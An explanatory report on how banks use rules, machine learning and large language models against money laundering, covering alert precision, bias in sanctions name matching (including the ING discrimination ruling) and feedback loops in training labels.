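# Bias, data security and legacy systems in banks' AI tools against money laundering

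## How banks search for laundered money and where machine learning is used

Money laundering means passing criminal proceeds through legitimate channels until their origin is hard to trace. A drug trafficker might buy a building with cash from drug sales and later sell it, so that the money looks like ordinary income from property. The Netherlands Court of Audit (2026), which gives this example, cites estimates that €15 billion to €20 billion is laundered in the Netherlands each year. *Fighting Money Laundering with Statistics and Machine Learning* (Jensen and Iosifidis, 2023) cites a United Nations estimate that laundering amounts to 2.1% to 4% of the world economy. All such figures are rough because successful laundering goes undetected.

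Bank accounts are central to money laundering, so governments have made banks responsible for much of the search for it. More than 200 jurisdictions have committed to the standards of the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body. These standards require banks to know who their customers are and to report suspicious behaviour. Banks that neglect these duties can face large fines. The Australian bank Westpac agreed to pay A$1.3 billion, according to *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Money Laundering Risks in the Banking System* (2023). Staff cannot inspect millions of payments by hand, so banks use software to select cases for closer review. Some of that software now uses machine learning, which finds patterns in data instead of following rules written by a person.

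### One customer's path through the checks

*Gevolgen groot, opbrengsten onbekend* (2026), the full Dutch version of the audit by the Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer), contains a fictional case that illustrates the process. The customer owns a small building firm that mostly does odd jobs. In the first half of 2023, the firm receives €100,000 in invoice payments from businesses in related trades, which is plausible. It also receives €50,000 from another account in five transfers with descriptions such as "loan part 1". The owner takes out €50,000 in cash in 25 withdrawals and cannot produce any documents for the loan.

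The checks on this customer begin when the firm opens its account. Customer due diligence covers who a customer is, what the account is for and where the money comes from. The bank records the owner's identity, the line of business and the expected income, and uses these details to assign a risk rating, such as low, medium or high. That rating often determines how soon the bank repeats the checks. The law requires stricter checks for some customers, notably "politically exposed persons" such as politicians and judges. Staff may also search the news for reports that link a customer to crime. Chernakov, Jafarnejad and Frank (2026), in *An Agentic LLM Framework for Adverse Media Screening in AML Compliance*, automate this search with a large language model (LLM), an AI model trained on text. Their system searches the web, retrieves relevant documents and computes a risk score for each person.

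The bank also runs sanctions screening, in which software compares names and payment details with official lists of sanctioned people and organisations. Screening is narrower than the other checks because it tests only whether the builder, or the other party to a payment, is on a list.

Once the account is in use, the bank starts transaction monitoring, an automated search of customers' payments for patterns that may indicate laundering. The builder's cash withdrawals or the unexplained loan could each lead to an alert, which marks a customer or payment for review. An analyst then compares the activity with the due diligence file, looks at who sent the money and may ask the owner for documents. If the analyst finds the explanation convincing, they dismiss the alert as a false positive, an alert on a legitimate customer or payment.

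Otherwise the bank reports the case to the national financial intelligence unit (FIU), which passes suspicious cases to criminal investigators. In most countries the bank files a suspicious activity report. Dutch banks instead report "unusual" transactions, which requires less research from the bank and leaves the FIU to decide what is suspicious. New European rules will end this difference in 2027.

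Banks may not disclose information about their alerts, and Jensen and Iosifidis note that banks generally receive little feedback on the reports they file. This matters for machine learning because a bank has a record of which customers its staff reported but rarely learns which of them were laundering money.

### Fixed rules and four kinds of model

Traditional monitoring systems use fixed rules. A typical rule might raise an alert whenever a customer deposits or withdraws more than €10,000 in cash at once. Such rules are easy to understand, for launderers as well as banks. Banks in the United States must report all currency transactions above $10,000, so launderers split larger sums into smaller ones, a practice known as smurfing. The builder's withdrawals average only €2,000, so the €10,000 rule would not flag them. A second rule on total cash per month might, but it would also flag many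 firms that handle cash for ordinary reasons.

A supervised model learns from labelled past cases. The bank describes each account by a list of numbers x, such as total cash withdrawn, the number of new payers and the share of income that arrives as loans. Each past account also has a label y, which is 1 if it should have led to a report and 0 if not. The model uses these examples to estimate the probability that a new account should lead to a report, F(x) = P(y = 1 | x), and the system raises an alert when F(x) reaches a threshold ε set by the bank. Signals that cross no limit alone, such as the builder's cash, the new lender and the small size of the firm, might together produce a high score. The review *Tracking financial crime through code and law* (2025) summarises a 2020 test at a Norwegian bank in which such a model cut manual reviews by 51% but missed 20% of the suspicious cases.

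Anomaly detectors need no labels, because they look for records that differ from the rest. One design, the autoencoder, is a neural network that compresses each record into a few numbers and then tries to rebuild the original from them. It rebuilds common patterns more accurately than odd ones, so a large error marks an unusual record. Jensen and Iosifidis describe a study that applied this method to 819,990 Brazilian firms and picked out 20 as high-risk. Another design, the isolation forest, repeatedly splits the data at random and treats records that end up alone after a few splits as unusual. Either method could in principle pick up a form of laundering that no bank has seen before. But unusual behaviour is often innocent, as when a customer has sold a house, and without labels it is hard to tell how well a detector works. Jensen and Iosifidis found that studies of such methods often contain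 little evaluation of performance.

A graph neural network represents accounts as points and payments as the lines between them. The model starts with each account's features and repeatedly mixes in those of its neighbours. After two rounds, an account's score also reflects accounts two payments away. This helps detect schemes in which each account looks harmless on its own. *AI Application in Anti-Money Laundering for Sustainable and Transparent Financial Systems* (2025) mentions two of them: "gather–scatter", where many accounts pay into one that then pays out to many, and circular flows that bring money back to its origin.

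Banks can also use network information without a graph neural network. *Extracting Money Laundering Transactions from Quasi-Temporal Graph Representation* (2026) computes network features and anomaly scores for every account, adds those of the sender and recipient to each transaction, and trains an ordinary supervised model on the result. The paper proposes running this model in periodic batches, as a second stage after a conservative set of rules. Speed matters less than in card fraud because banks often have weeks to file a report; the paper cites a window of 60 calendar days.

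LLMs are mostly used after another system has raised an alert. *Co-Investigator AI* (Naik, Dintakurthi and colleagues, 2025) describes separate LLM agents that plan the investigation, identify the type of crime, gather outside information and check the draft report against regulatory requirements. Some banks already use agents for part of this work. The Omaha bank FNBO says they halve the time needed to research an alert (Crosman, 2026, *How FNBO uses agentic AI to investigate financial crime*). The evidence on quality is less encouraging, since the best of 14 models passed only 43% of the investigation tests described in *Can AI spot AML red flags?* (Randall, 2026).

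### Why most alerts are false

Judging any of these systems requires three measures. Recall is the share of true cases that the system finds. Precision is the share of alerts that are true cases. The false positive rate is the share of legitimate customers who trigger an alert.

Suppose a bank has 1,000,000 customers, of whom 1,000 launder money. A system with 80% recall finds 800 of them. With a false positive rate of 2%, it also raises alerts on 2% of the 999,000 legitimate customers, which adds 19,980 false alerts. Analysts must then work through 20,780 alerts to find 800 launderers, so precision is about 4%. In general, if p is the share of customers who launder money, r is recall and f is the false positive rate, then

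precision = rp / (rp + f(1 − p)).

When p is as small as 0.001, false alerts outnumber true ones unless f is also tiny. The table shows this by varying the example.

| Recall | False positive rate | True alerts | False alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2% | 800 | 19,980 | 3.8% |
| 100% | 2% | 1,000 | 19,980 | 4.8% |
| 80% | 0.2% | 800 | 1,998 | 28.6% |
| 80% | 0.08% | 800 | 799 | 50.0% |

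Even a system that found every launderer would have a precision below 5% at the original false positive rate. For half of the alerts to be true, that rate would have to fall below 0.1%. The bank can reduce false alerts by raising the threshold ε, but it will usually lose some true ones too. Overall accuracy is not a useful measure, because a system that never raised an alert would be right about 99.9% of these customers.

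Jensen and Iosifidis cite over 98% as the share of alerts that can be false in practice. This is different from the false positive rate. In the example, 96% of alerts are false, while the false positive rate is 2%. It is not always clear which measure published comparisons use. *AI Application in Anti-Money Laundering for Sustainable and Transparent Financial Systems* credits one hybrid model with "false positives below 3%", against more than 95% for rule-based systems. If the first number is a false positive rate and the second a share of alerts, the comparison is of little use.

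Percentage improvements also need careful interpretation. *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Money Laundering Risks in the Banking System* describes an older pilot at United Overseas Bank in Singapore, in which machine learning increased true positives in transaction monitoring by 5% and cut false positives by 40%. The same changes would give 840 true and 11,988 false alerts in the example. Analysts would have almost 8,000 fewer cases to review, but precision would only reach about 6.5%.

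*Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) presents a system for finding money mules, people who let criminals move money through their accounts. During one month of live use with three analysts, over 89% of its alerts were useful, compared with 61% under the existing rules. Those rules were already far better than the 98% figure would suggest, so that figure is a poor guide to any particular system. The trial was short, and the share of useful alerts does not show how many mules the system missed.

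### The scale of the work in the Netherlands

Dutch banks filed nearly 250,000 reports of unusual transactions in 2020 and more than 530,000 in 2024, according to the Netherlands Court of Audit. Banks put their compliance costs at €1.16 billion in 2021 and about €1.6 billion in 2024, an increase of 16.7% after inflation. The eight banks in the audit had 13,000 full-time posts for this work in 2024, while the FIU had 64, or about one for every 200 at the banks. The 2024 costs come to roughly €3,000 per report, although they also cover checks on the many customers banks never report.

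The results of this effort are unknown. The Algemene Rekenkamer could not establish how many reports concerned actual laundering, and excessive checking may partly explain the growth in reports. It also scored the quality of 647 reports from five larger banks on a scale from 1 to 6, and the banks' averages ranged from 2.7 to 4.9. At one large bank, quality dropped considerably when it filed many reports in a short period, mainly because it relied on standard texts. The Algemene Rekenkamer saw indications that deadlines agreed with the supervisor, De Nederlandsche Bank (DNB), could explain these peaks. A bank that trains a supervised model on its past reports may be using some low-quality reports as examples of good detection.

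DutchNews' *Banks expect to cut 2,600 money laundering check jobs* (2025) cites a newspaper report that banks plan to cut about a fifth of their jobs checking for money laundering within two years as AI takes over routine work.

### How widely banks use machine learning

Much of the evidence on adoption comes from companies that sell the technology. The Dutch supervisor DNB has no product to promote, but its report *Integrity Supervision in Focus 2026* (2026) covers only the Netherlands and gives no percentages. The report finds that Dutch banks "still rely heavily on traditional business rules". DNB currently sees the most added value in tools that support analysts, for example by helping them find documents or organise their findings. Only a few banks are exploring models that help detect risk in transaction monitoring, due diligence or data flows.

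*The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), produced by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance with support from the British government, found that 28% of the financial firms that answered were piloting AI for anti-money-laundering and customer identity checks, and another 24% had fully deployed it. The industry sample contained 203 fintechs and 149 traditional institutions. Fintechs are generally ahead in adopting AI, so the share among banks alone may well be lower.

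Two industry surveys report similar rates of routine use. Chartis Research's *AI in Financial Crime and Compliance* (2025) surveyed 125 banks and similar institutions. Just over 20% had AI in operation for monitoring transactions for laundering, including 5% that used it at scale. About one in three had AI in operation for fraud prevention. In the same survey, 65% of institutions used machine learning in transaction monitoring, which presumably includes pilots and experiments by individual staff. The web address of Hawk, a vendor of anti-money-laundering software, appears on the report's cover, and the company promotes the results in *Where banks are using AI financial crime compliance today*.

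The other survey covered 850 members of a professional association for anti-money-laundering specialists. In SAS's *Anti-money laundering pros find expanding uses for AI but adoption remains slow*, 18% of respondents reported having AI or machine learning in production, 18% were piloting it and 40% had no plans to adopt it. SAS sells anti-money-laundering software, and KPMG, which contributed to the study, sells advice.

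Both companies would benefit if AI adoption looked normal, but their figures for production use are no higher than Cambridge's. The surveys suggest that around a fifth to a quarter of institutions routinely use AI somewhere in this work, but they count different things, and none shows how many alerts come from a model. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority also surveyed British firms in 2026. Burges Salmon's *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services* (2026) expects the results by the end of the year.

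### Where the three risks arise

The builder's path also shows the first risk of these systems, which is that alerts fall unequally on different groups of people. This can happen wherever software or staff assess the customer. A line of business may raise the initial risk rating, a name may resemble one on a sanctions list, and a payment to relatives abroad may raise a monitoring score. DNB warns that models may inadvertently use correlations that act as proxies for sensitive personal characteristics, and adds that people and systems without AI can also be biased. The Netherlands Court of Audit found signs of discrimination in Dutch checks, but it did not examine the banks' own criteria, so it could not trace those signs to an algorithm.

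Confidential data is at risk of exposure throughout the process, because the file grows at every step. By the end, it contains the owner's identity documents, a detailed payment history, the names of clients and the lender, and the analyst's notes, and it shows that a confidential report exists. Every additional tool that needs some of this material, such as an LLM that drafts reports, is another place it could leak from. In the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance survey, 74% of industry respondents named data privacy and protection among the main risks of AI.

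The third risk is in the data feeds. Many banks still hold accounts or process payments on legacy systems, older software that was not built to supply data to modern models. If such a system cuts off the description "loan part 1" or sends the records of cash withdrawals too late, the model scores the account on incomplete data and may not raise an alert. In the Chartis Research survey, 62% ranked limited or poor-quality training data as their main technical obstacle to using more AI, and 55% ranked integration with existing systems second.

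## Name screening and why some names produce more alerts

Sanctions screening can produce more alerts for some names than others even before a customer makes a payment. Once payments begin, it may also cover the text in the payment description field. Exact matching would miss variant spellings of a listed name, so most systems use fuzzy matching, which scores how similar two names are and treats a close enough pair as a possible match.

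### From a name to an alert

The software first cleans the text. Huyut (2026), in *Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?*, built a test system that converts names to lower case, replaces accented letters with plain ones and removes punctuation. Cleaning cannot restore missing text, such as the end of a long name that older bank software has cut off.

Next, the software selects candidates, because comparing every customer in detail with every listed person would take too long. OpenSanctions, an organisation that merges sanctions lists and other watchlists, uses an index of short letter sequences and identifiers such as passport numbers. Records that share nothing in the index never reach the detailed comparison, as Smith, Sesodia and colleagues explain in *OpenSanctions Pairs* (2026). A true match lost at this stage produces no alert, so no analyst reviews it. *Evaluating Blocking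 Biases in Entity Matching* (2024) describes how candidate selection can lose more true matches for a minority group than for the majority.

The software then gives each remaining pair a similarity score, usually from 0 to 100, and raises an alert if the score reaches a threshold. Huyut set the threshold at 85. An analyst reviews the alert, can compare birth dates, and passes unresolved cases to a more senior investigator.

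### One threshold, different names

A common way to score similarity is edit distance, also called Levenshtein distance. It is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into the other. Dividing by the length of the longer text makes short and long names comparable:

similarity(a, b) = 1 − d(a, b) / max(|a|, |b|),

where d is the edit distance and |a| is the number of characters in a.

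A similarity threshold of 70% matches "Mohammed" with "Muhammad", which are two spellings of one name, but also "Hassan" with "Hussain", which are different names. "Mohammed" becomes "Muhammad" after two substitutions, o to u and e to a, and two edits in eight letters give a similarity of 75%. "Hassan" becomes "Hussain" after one substitution and one insertion, and two edits in seven letters give 71%.

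A threshold of 73% would separate them, but it would miss other spelling variants. Huyut gives "Abdurrahman" as the Turkish spelling of "Abd al-Rahman", and that pair scores only 69% when the hyphen is replaced by a space.

| Pair | Edits | Characters in longer name | Similarity | Same name? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mohammed / Muhammad | 2 | 8 | 75% | Yes |
| Hassan / Hussain | 2 | 7 | 71% | No |
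| Abd al Rahman / Abdurrahman | 4 | 13 | 69% | Yes |

Any threshold low enough to match the third pair also matches the second. Edit distance counts changed letters but doesn't account for which changes are common between languages.

Other methods fix particular weaknesses. Jaro-Winkler similarity gives more weight to agreement at the start of a name. Token sort puts the words in alphabetical order before comparing them, so "Hassan Ali" and "Ali Hassan" become identical. Token set scores two names on the words they share, with a full score if every word of the shorter name appears in the longer one. This finds people who leave out a middle name, but a first name alone can also match a listed person's full name.

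### Why the same groups face false alerts and missed matches

Many people on sanctions lists have names from languages that do not use the Latin alphabet. There is often no single correct way to transliterate these names, or rewrite them in Latin letters. OpenSanctions' *More than a Technical Problem* explains that Arabic and Hebrew leave many vowels unwritten, so people may fill them in differently. Chinese names lose information when converted to Latin letters, so distinct names can look the same. Migrants may also adapt their names, and the article gives the hypothetical example of one man who appears in records as "Mohammed Al-Fulan", "Mo Alfolan" and "Mike Fuller".

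If a bank sets its matching threshold low enough to catch variant spellings of a name, it also flags more people whose names merely look similar. This trade-off affects customers much less when their names have only one usual spelling.

Common names cause false alerts even when they are spelled correctly. Smith and colleagues found two men called Khalid Mehmood on Pakistan's list of proscribed persons, whose records differ in identity number, father's name and home town. OpenSanctions' rule-based software scored the pair 0.98 out of 1. Outside banking, *A Quarter of US-Trained Scientists Eventually Leave* (2025) reports an attempt to link graduates to publications by name. About 6% of candidate links were correct for names a model classed as East Asian, and the rate was substantially higher for West European names.

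The make-up of the list matters as well. Suppose it contains n people whose names come from the same tradition as a customer's, and each has a probability q of matching that customer by chance. The customer's risk of at least one false alert is then

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ ≈ nq, when nq is small.

With 200 such entries and a probability of 1 in 200,000, the risk is 0.1%. With 2,000 entries and a probability of 1 in 100,000, it is about 2%. In this invented example, a group with ten times as many entries and names twice as likely to clash faces twenty times as many false alerts under the same threshold. Shahbazi, Danevski and colleagues (2023) tested 13 matching methods in *Through the Fairness Lens* and found unfair results both when a group's names were more alike and when the data over-represented the group.

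### Two customers against ING

In July 2024, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights ruled that the Dutch bank ING had discriminated against two customers through its sanctions screening. The English version of its press release, *ING discriminates against two customers by blocking and verifying payments* (Human Rights Board, 2024), describes both cases.

The first customer, Jalal Et-Talabi, moved €100 from an account elsewhere to his own ING account and mentioned his brother in the description. ING blocked the payment and asked for the brother's full name, address and date of birth. It did the same with another transfer, and nobody at the bank would tell him why. According to the press release, the description contained the brother's last name, but NL Times' *Customers sue ING Bank, allege racial profiling in anti-terror screening* quotes it as "100 euros cash Abdelhamid", and Abdelhamid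 is a first name.

DutchNews.nl's *ING carried out extra checks on clients with foreign names* (2024) names the second customer as Anne Busser-Mohamed. ING blocked several of her payments because the descriptions contained her husband's name. Each time it asked for the same details about him, although its policy was to ask only once. ING admitted this was a mistake.

ING argued that it had no gentler way of keeping sanctioned people out of the payment system. It said regulators would punish it severely for letting a single payment through, and that it handled too many payments to investigate each possible match before contacting the customer. It almost never had further information about people who were not its customers. The bank also argued that the public interest in enforcing sanctions outweighed the inconvenience.

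The Institute found no direct discrimination, because ING had not selected customers by origin. But most people on the lists have names that do not sound Dutch, so searching for partial matches mainly affected people of non-Dutch origin. Dutch law allows such indirect discrimination only if it serves a legitimate aim by suitable, necessary and proportionate means. The Institute accepted the aim and found ING's fear of missing a payment understandable, but held that ING had not shown its method was necessary or proportionate, given the many unjustified blocks and the harm to the people affected. The Institute also gave heavy weight to ING's failure to explain the checks.

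ING's software searched for parts of listed names and allowed for typing errors, and an employee then decided whether to block the payment. The ruling therefore concerns fuzzy matching combined with human judgement, and it did not find a machine-learning model at fault.

Van Praag (2024), a law professor and practising lawyer, blames Dutch policy more than ING in *Sanctiecontroles*. Van Praag notes that a bank can check its own customers against the birth dates it holds without contacting them, but has to ask questions about everyone else. Guidance from the Dutch finance ministry leaves almost no room for residual risk, while European rules on instant payments do not require banks to screen the recipient. Van Praag also doubts that searching payment descriptions is useful, since nobody evading sanctions would need to write the sanctioned person's name there. That is a strong objection to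 the checks in these two cases, but it does not excuse ING's silence towards its customers.

ING could not produce figures on how many payments it had rightly stopped, and Van Praag criticises the Institute for accepting the method as suitable anyway. Without such figures, nobody can weigh the benefit of the checks against the harm. The rulings are not binding, and the Institute had reached the opposite conclusion in a similar case in 2023. ING promised to explain its questions more clearly. In 2025 it apologised and said it would ask fewer questions (DutchNews.nl, 2025).

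### A missed match at Bank of Scotland

The Office of Financial Sanctions Implementation (OFSI), part of the British finance ministry, fined Bank of Scotland £160,000 for the opposite error. OFSI's *Imposition of Monetary Penalty* (2026) describes what went wrong.

On 6 February 2023, a person under British sanctions against Russia opened an account at Halifax with a British passport that spelled their name differently from the sanctions list. The forename had one character changed and one added, the middle name was missing, and the surname had one character changed. These character changes are common when people transliterate Russian names into English, yet the software raised no sanctions alert.

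A separate check for politically exposed persons raised an alert the next day, because the bank used a commercial list for that check which included the passport spelling. It had no such list for sanctions screening. On 20 February, a member of staff searched the news and found that the customer had been sanctioned, but wrongly concluded that both the EU and the UK had since lifted the sanctions, when only the EU had. The account stayed open until 24 February, and £75,000 came in during those last days. In total, the bank processed 24 payments worth £77,383.39.

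OFSI thought the bank might have prevented the failure by making the software recognise the character changes or by adding spelling variants to its list. Neither needs an advanced model. OFSI's *Sanctions compliance in practice* (2026) advises firms to ask whether their screening can handle such variants and to tell staff exactly when and to whom to escalate a concern.

### Language models against fuzzy matching

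LLMs might reduce both errors, because their training exposes them to many spellings and abbreviations. Allen and Hatfield (2025) tested this at the US Federal Reserve Board in *Can LLMs Improve Sanctions Screening in the Financial System?*. They compared each of 260 organisation names and 429 street addresses from American sanctions lists with four texts: an identical one, a different way of writing it, a similar one that referred to something else, and an unrelated one. For example, "Havin Bank Limited" should match "Havin Bank Ltd" but not "Haven Banking Co." Each model made 2,756 comparisons.

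Allen and Hatfield tested a larger and a smaller model from each of four families: Claude, Llama, Mistral and Nova. Each model scored every pair from 0 to 100. On average across thresholds from 80 to 95, the larger models produced 92% fewer false positives than the best fuzzy method and found 11% more true matches. The smaller models also found 11% more true matches and produced 80% fewer false positives.

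The size of the gain in detection depends largely on what the models are compared with. They found 40% more matches than the average fuzzy method on uncleaned text. Cleaning the text reduced that lead to about 17%, and using the best fuzzy method narrowed it to 11%. The reduction in false positives hardly changed. But half of the comparisons in the study were true matches, which are rare in a real bank, so the study does not show what share of a bank's alerts would be correct.

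The slowness of the larger models is a serious obstacle. They took about three minutes for 400 comparisons, more than 10,000 times longer than the fuzzy methods, which took about seven milliseconds. Banks can tolerate such delays more easily when opening an account than when processing a payment.

Allen and Hatfield therefore built a cascade, in which fast methods settle the easy cases and an LLM handles the rest. Identical texts score 100 immediately. For all other pairs, the system computes a fuzzy score, treats anything below 45 as a non-match and anything above 98 as a match, and sends the rest to the LLM. This cut the larger models' runtime by 45% with practically no loss of accuracy. Using only the fastest model halved the remaining time. Allen and Hatfield chose the two limits by inspecting their own results, so a bank would have to set its own.

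The study provides little information about fairness between people. Allen and Hatfield left out personal names because judging their many phonetic transliterations was beyond the study's scope. They also chose ten countries whose data they felt able to check, based on "language, alphabet, and personal experience": Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, New Zealand, Spain, the United Kingdom and the United States. Yet they note that Russian, Arabic, Chinese and Farsi are the most common languages of origin on the American lists, and standard text cleaning works less well for these languages.

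A cascade could preserve the existing inequality. A customer whose name exactly matches a listed person's scores 100 before the LLM is involved, and an unusual transliteration that scores below 45 never reaches it. Banks would need to test both limits on personal names from different languages.

### Tests on personal names

Huyut's test, published in November 2026, addresses the problem more directly. It used 7,103 entries for people on the British and EU sanctions lists and 12,200 invented customers, 1,200 of whom represented listed people. Huyut divided these 1,200 into six groups of 200 and wrote the names in each group in a different way. The first version of the screening used fuzzy matching with the token-set method. The second added embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a language model computes from each name so that similar names get similar lists, even in different alphabets.

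| How the customer's name differed from the list | Found by fuzzy matching | Found with embeddings added |
|---|---|---|
| Identical | 100% | 100% |
| Listed alias | 100% | 100% |
| Different word order or missing part | 100% | 100% |
| Typing errors | 99% | 99.5% |
| Turkish spelling of a Cyrillic name | 90.5% | 96% |
| Turkish spelling of an Arabic-origin name | 69% | 74% |

The system had an overall recall of 93% and handled typing errors and differences in word order well, but it missed almost a third of the Turkish spellings of Arabic-origin names. Embeddings reduced that share, but the system still missed more than a quarter of these spellings.

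Huyut then asked three LLMs to review the alerts under a written bank policy. The models passed between 0.6 and 16.9 innocent customers per 1,000 screened to the next level of review, compared with 24.4 under a simple rule based on birth dates. Much of this reduction came from invented customers who shared a listed person's birth date but had a different surname, a combination that is probably rare in practice.

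The models also dismissed 1.6% to 2.2% of the listed people who had triggered an alert, while the rule dismissed none. These figures exclude 21 test customers whose birth dates Huyut found to be faulty after the original analysis, which had suggested that the models were about as safe as the rule. One model treated small date differences as proof of a different person, another mistook reordered or misspelled names for different ones, and the third often described the match correctly but still dismissed it.

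Smith and colleagues obtained better results on real records. Their collection contains 755,540 pairs that OpenSanctions had already labelled, including 284,808 pairs of people. OpenSanctions' rule-based software had a recall of 99.4% but a precision of 84.5%. The best LLM had an F1 score, which combines recall and precision, of 99.0%, compared with 91.3% for the rules. But answering "match" every time would score 87%, because most of the pairs are matches. About 94% of the records have names in Latin letters and only 0.1% in Arabic script, so the averages are almost no guide to performance on Arabic-script names. The LLMs' remaining errors were concentrated in pairs written in different alphabets and pairs with small discrepancies, such as dates one day apart.

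### Which safeguards help

A birth date is the most useful addition to a name, because it can clear most people who merely share a name with someone on a list. The comparison has to allow for errors. In Huyut's test, a rule that required an exact match missed 49% of the listed people who had triggered alerts, because the test deliberately included small date discrepancies for half of them. Huyut suggests using a fixed rule to compare dates and an LLM to judge only the name, but has not tested this combination. For common names, a bank may also need an identity number or a parent's name.

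Second identifiers work much less well for payments, because a bank rarely knows the birth date of a person who banks elsewhere. It could ask its own customer, but that is the burden the ING customers complained about. Narrowing the search would help more, for example by no longer screening payment descriptions, but a bank can do that only if its supervisor accepts the remaining risk.

Comparing names in their original script avoids some of the ambiguity of transliteration. Huyut attributes the larger gain for Cyrillic names to the many list entries that include the original spelling. But LLMs do not necessarily match names well in their original script. *Same Entity, Different Script* (Gopal, Patil and colleagues, 2026) tested a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on pairs of names that belonged to the same person. With questions in Marathi, the model recognised 35.1% of the pairs in Latin letters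 but only 8.5% in Devanagari, the script used for Hindi and Marathi. In a second test, with Malayalam names and questions, it recognised 5.3%. These pairs included pseudonyms and nicknames, so they were harder to match than ordinary spelling variants.

Much of the failure came from a badly placed threshold. Adding a constant to the model's scores for Devanagari names raised balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on matching and non-matching pairs, from 52.5% to 87.9%. Banks that use such models may therefore need to check the threshold separately for each script. They could also train models on the structure of names. Chourasia, Kapoor and Patil (2026) taught an LLM first to identify the parts of Indian names and then to match them, and report high precision in *Structure-Guided Entity Resolution*.

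Lists of cleared customers prevent repeated questions. Once an analyst has confirmed that a customer's husband is not the man on the sanctions list, the system can suppress the same alert next time. Each clearance should cover one person and one sanctions entry, and should lapse if either record changes. Otherwise the bank might overlook someone who is added to the sanctions list later. Lists of cleared customers don't prevent first alerts or missed matches, and Busser-Mohamed's case shows that a policy of asking once helps little if the bank doesn't follow it.

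Even with these measures in place, a bank has to report error rates by name origin to know whether its errors still fall mainly on certain groups. Shahbazi and colleagues found precision and recall more revealing than most other fairness metrics for this kind of matching. Banks do not record their customers' ethnicity, and guessing it from names introduces errors. They can avoid this problem by testing their systems with invented customers whose names come from known languages. These tests also reveal missed matches, which a review of past alerts cannot do.

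## How risk factors and past investigations skew alerts

Transaction monitoring analyses payments and need not use customers' names, but its alerts can still fall mainly on certain groups. The risk factors that banks look for may be common among honest members of a group, such as recent migrants. A model trained on a bank's past investigations may also learn where the bank used to look, which can differ from where laundering takes place.

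### Risk factors that describe newcomers

The Financial Action Task Force and the European Commission list countries with weak controls against money laundering and terrorist financing, and banks must examine customers and payments connected with these "high-risk countries" more strictly. KPMG's *Onderzoek naar ervaren discriminatie van burgers bij de dienstverlening door banken* (2024), a study for the Dutch finance ministry, notes that African and Middle Eastern countries regularly appear on these lists. Cash also counts as a sign of risk because its origin is hard to trace. New accounts attract attention because the bank has no history to judge a payment against.

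Banks have a sensible reason to use each of these factors, but all three can have the same innocent cause. An international student who has just moved, for example, can match all three by opening an account, receiving rent money from parents abroad and depositing the cash they brought along.

Suppose a bank raises an alert whenever at least two of the three factors apply. Among established customers, each factor applies to 10% of people, independently of the others. The share who trigger an alert is then

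3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8%.

In this invented example, all newcomers have a new account, 60% receive payments from abroad and 30% deposit cash. A newcomer avoids an alert only if neither of the last two applies. The probability of that is 0.4 × 0.7 = 28%, so the other 72% trigger an alert. Newcomers face alerts about 26 times as often as established customers, although the rule does not use nationality.

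Scoring systems can overstate a customer's risk by counting one fact several times. Suppose one customer in 1,000 launders money, and each of three risk factors is three times as common among launderers as among other customers. If the factors were independent, having all three would raise a customer's odds of being a launderer from 1:999 to 27:999, a probability of 2.6%. If they always occurred together, the second and third would add no information, and the probability would be 0.3%. In that case, a system that treated them as independent would overstate the risk almost ninefold. A supervised model can in principle learn how the factors overlap, but only if its training data include enough newcomers with correct labels.

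Deleting nationality from the data does not stop it from skewing alerts, because payment destinations and account age act as proxies for it. Whether a rule that uses these proxies is indirect discrimination depends on its justification, as in the ING name cases.

Strict checks can also produce the behaviour that banks regard as risky. KPMG heard from experts that some groups avoid banks and keep cash, and that religious foundations and charities turn to cash when they cannot open a business account. A government memo quoted by the Algemene Rekenkamer describes a mosque whose bank did not believe it could collect so much money after a prayer. The mosque's board invited the bank to watch, but the bank declined. The mosque could not deposit the money, so it kept it on its premises. If a mosque in this position later finds a bank that will take the money, the deposit will be larger and look more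 suspicious.

### When customers nobody reviewed count as innocent

A bank training a supervised model has informed labels only for customers its staff have investigated. The simplest way to complete the training data is to label every customer whom staff reported as 1 and everyone else as 0, which treats customers nobody investigated as innocent.

A hypothetical bank has 90,000 customers in group A and 10,000 in group B. In each group, 0.5% launder money, so there are 450 launderers in A and 50 in B. The bank reviews 2% of group A and 6% of group B, choosing customers at random within each group. In this simplified example, a review always reaches the right answer.

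| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | 90,000 | 10,000 |
| Launderers | 450 | 50 |
| Customers reviewed | 1,800 | 600 |
| Launderers found | 9 | 3 |
| Launderers labelled innocent | 441 | 47 |
| Recorded rate | 0.01% | 0.03% |

The recorded rate is three times as high in group B, although the true rates are equal. If π is the true rate and v is the share of customers reviewed, then

recorded rate = π × v.

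A model trained on these labels learns the product and cannot separate its two parts. It can learn the difference between groups even without data on group membership, because a feature such as payments abroad can serve as a proxy. Testing the model on other customers from the same records would not reveal the error, because their labels are skewed in the same way.

The labels would still be unreliable if the groups really differed in risk. If 1% of group B laundered money, the bank would find six cases there instead of three. Its records would then show a rate six times group A's, when the true rate was only twice as high.

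In this example, the bank could repair its data by training only on customers it had reviewed. It found 9 launderers among the 1,800 people reviewed in A and 3 among the 600 reviewed in B, or 0.5% in each. But this works only because the bank chose whom to review at random. In practice, banks mostly review customers after an alert, so reviewed customers differ from the rest in the features the model uses.

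### How retraining keeps the gap open

In the next step, the model decides whom to review. The bank still has staff for 2,400 reviews a year, and the true rates remain at 0.5%. The table compares three ways of using the first year's scores against reviewing everyone at an equal rate. The numbers of launderers found are averages, so they may not be whole numbers.

| How the bank assigns next year's reviews | Reviews in A | Reviews in B | Found in A | Found in B |
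|---|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to the recorded rates | 1,800 | 600 | 9 | 3 |
| Only to the group with the higher score | 0 | 2,400 | 0 | 12 |
| In proportion to the square of the recorded rates | 1,200 | 1,200 | 6 | 6 |
| At the same rate in both groups | 2,160 | 240 | 10.8 | 1.2 |

If the bank assigns reviews in proportion to the recorded rates, customers in group B again have three times the chance of a review, and their rate in the new labels is again three times as high. More data does not correct the error, because each year's labels reflect the same uneven choice of whom to review.

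If the bank reviews only the customers with the highest scores, the gap grows. It carries out all 2,400 reviews in group B and finds 12 launderers there. Group A's recorded rate falls to zero, so the bank seems to have been right to ignore that group.

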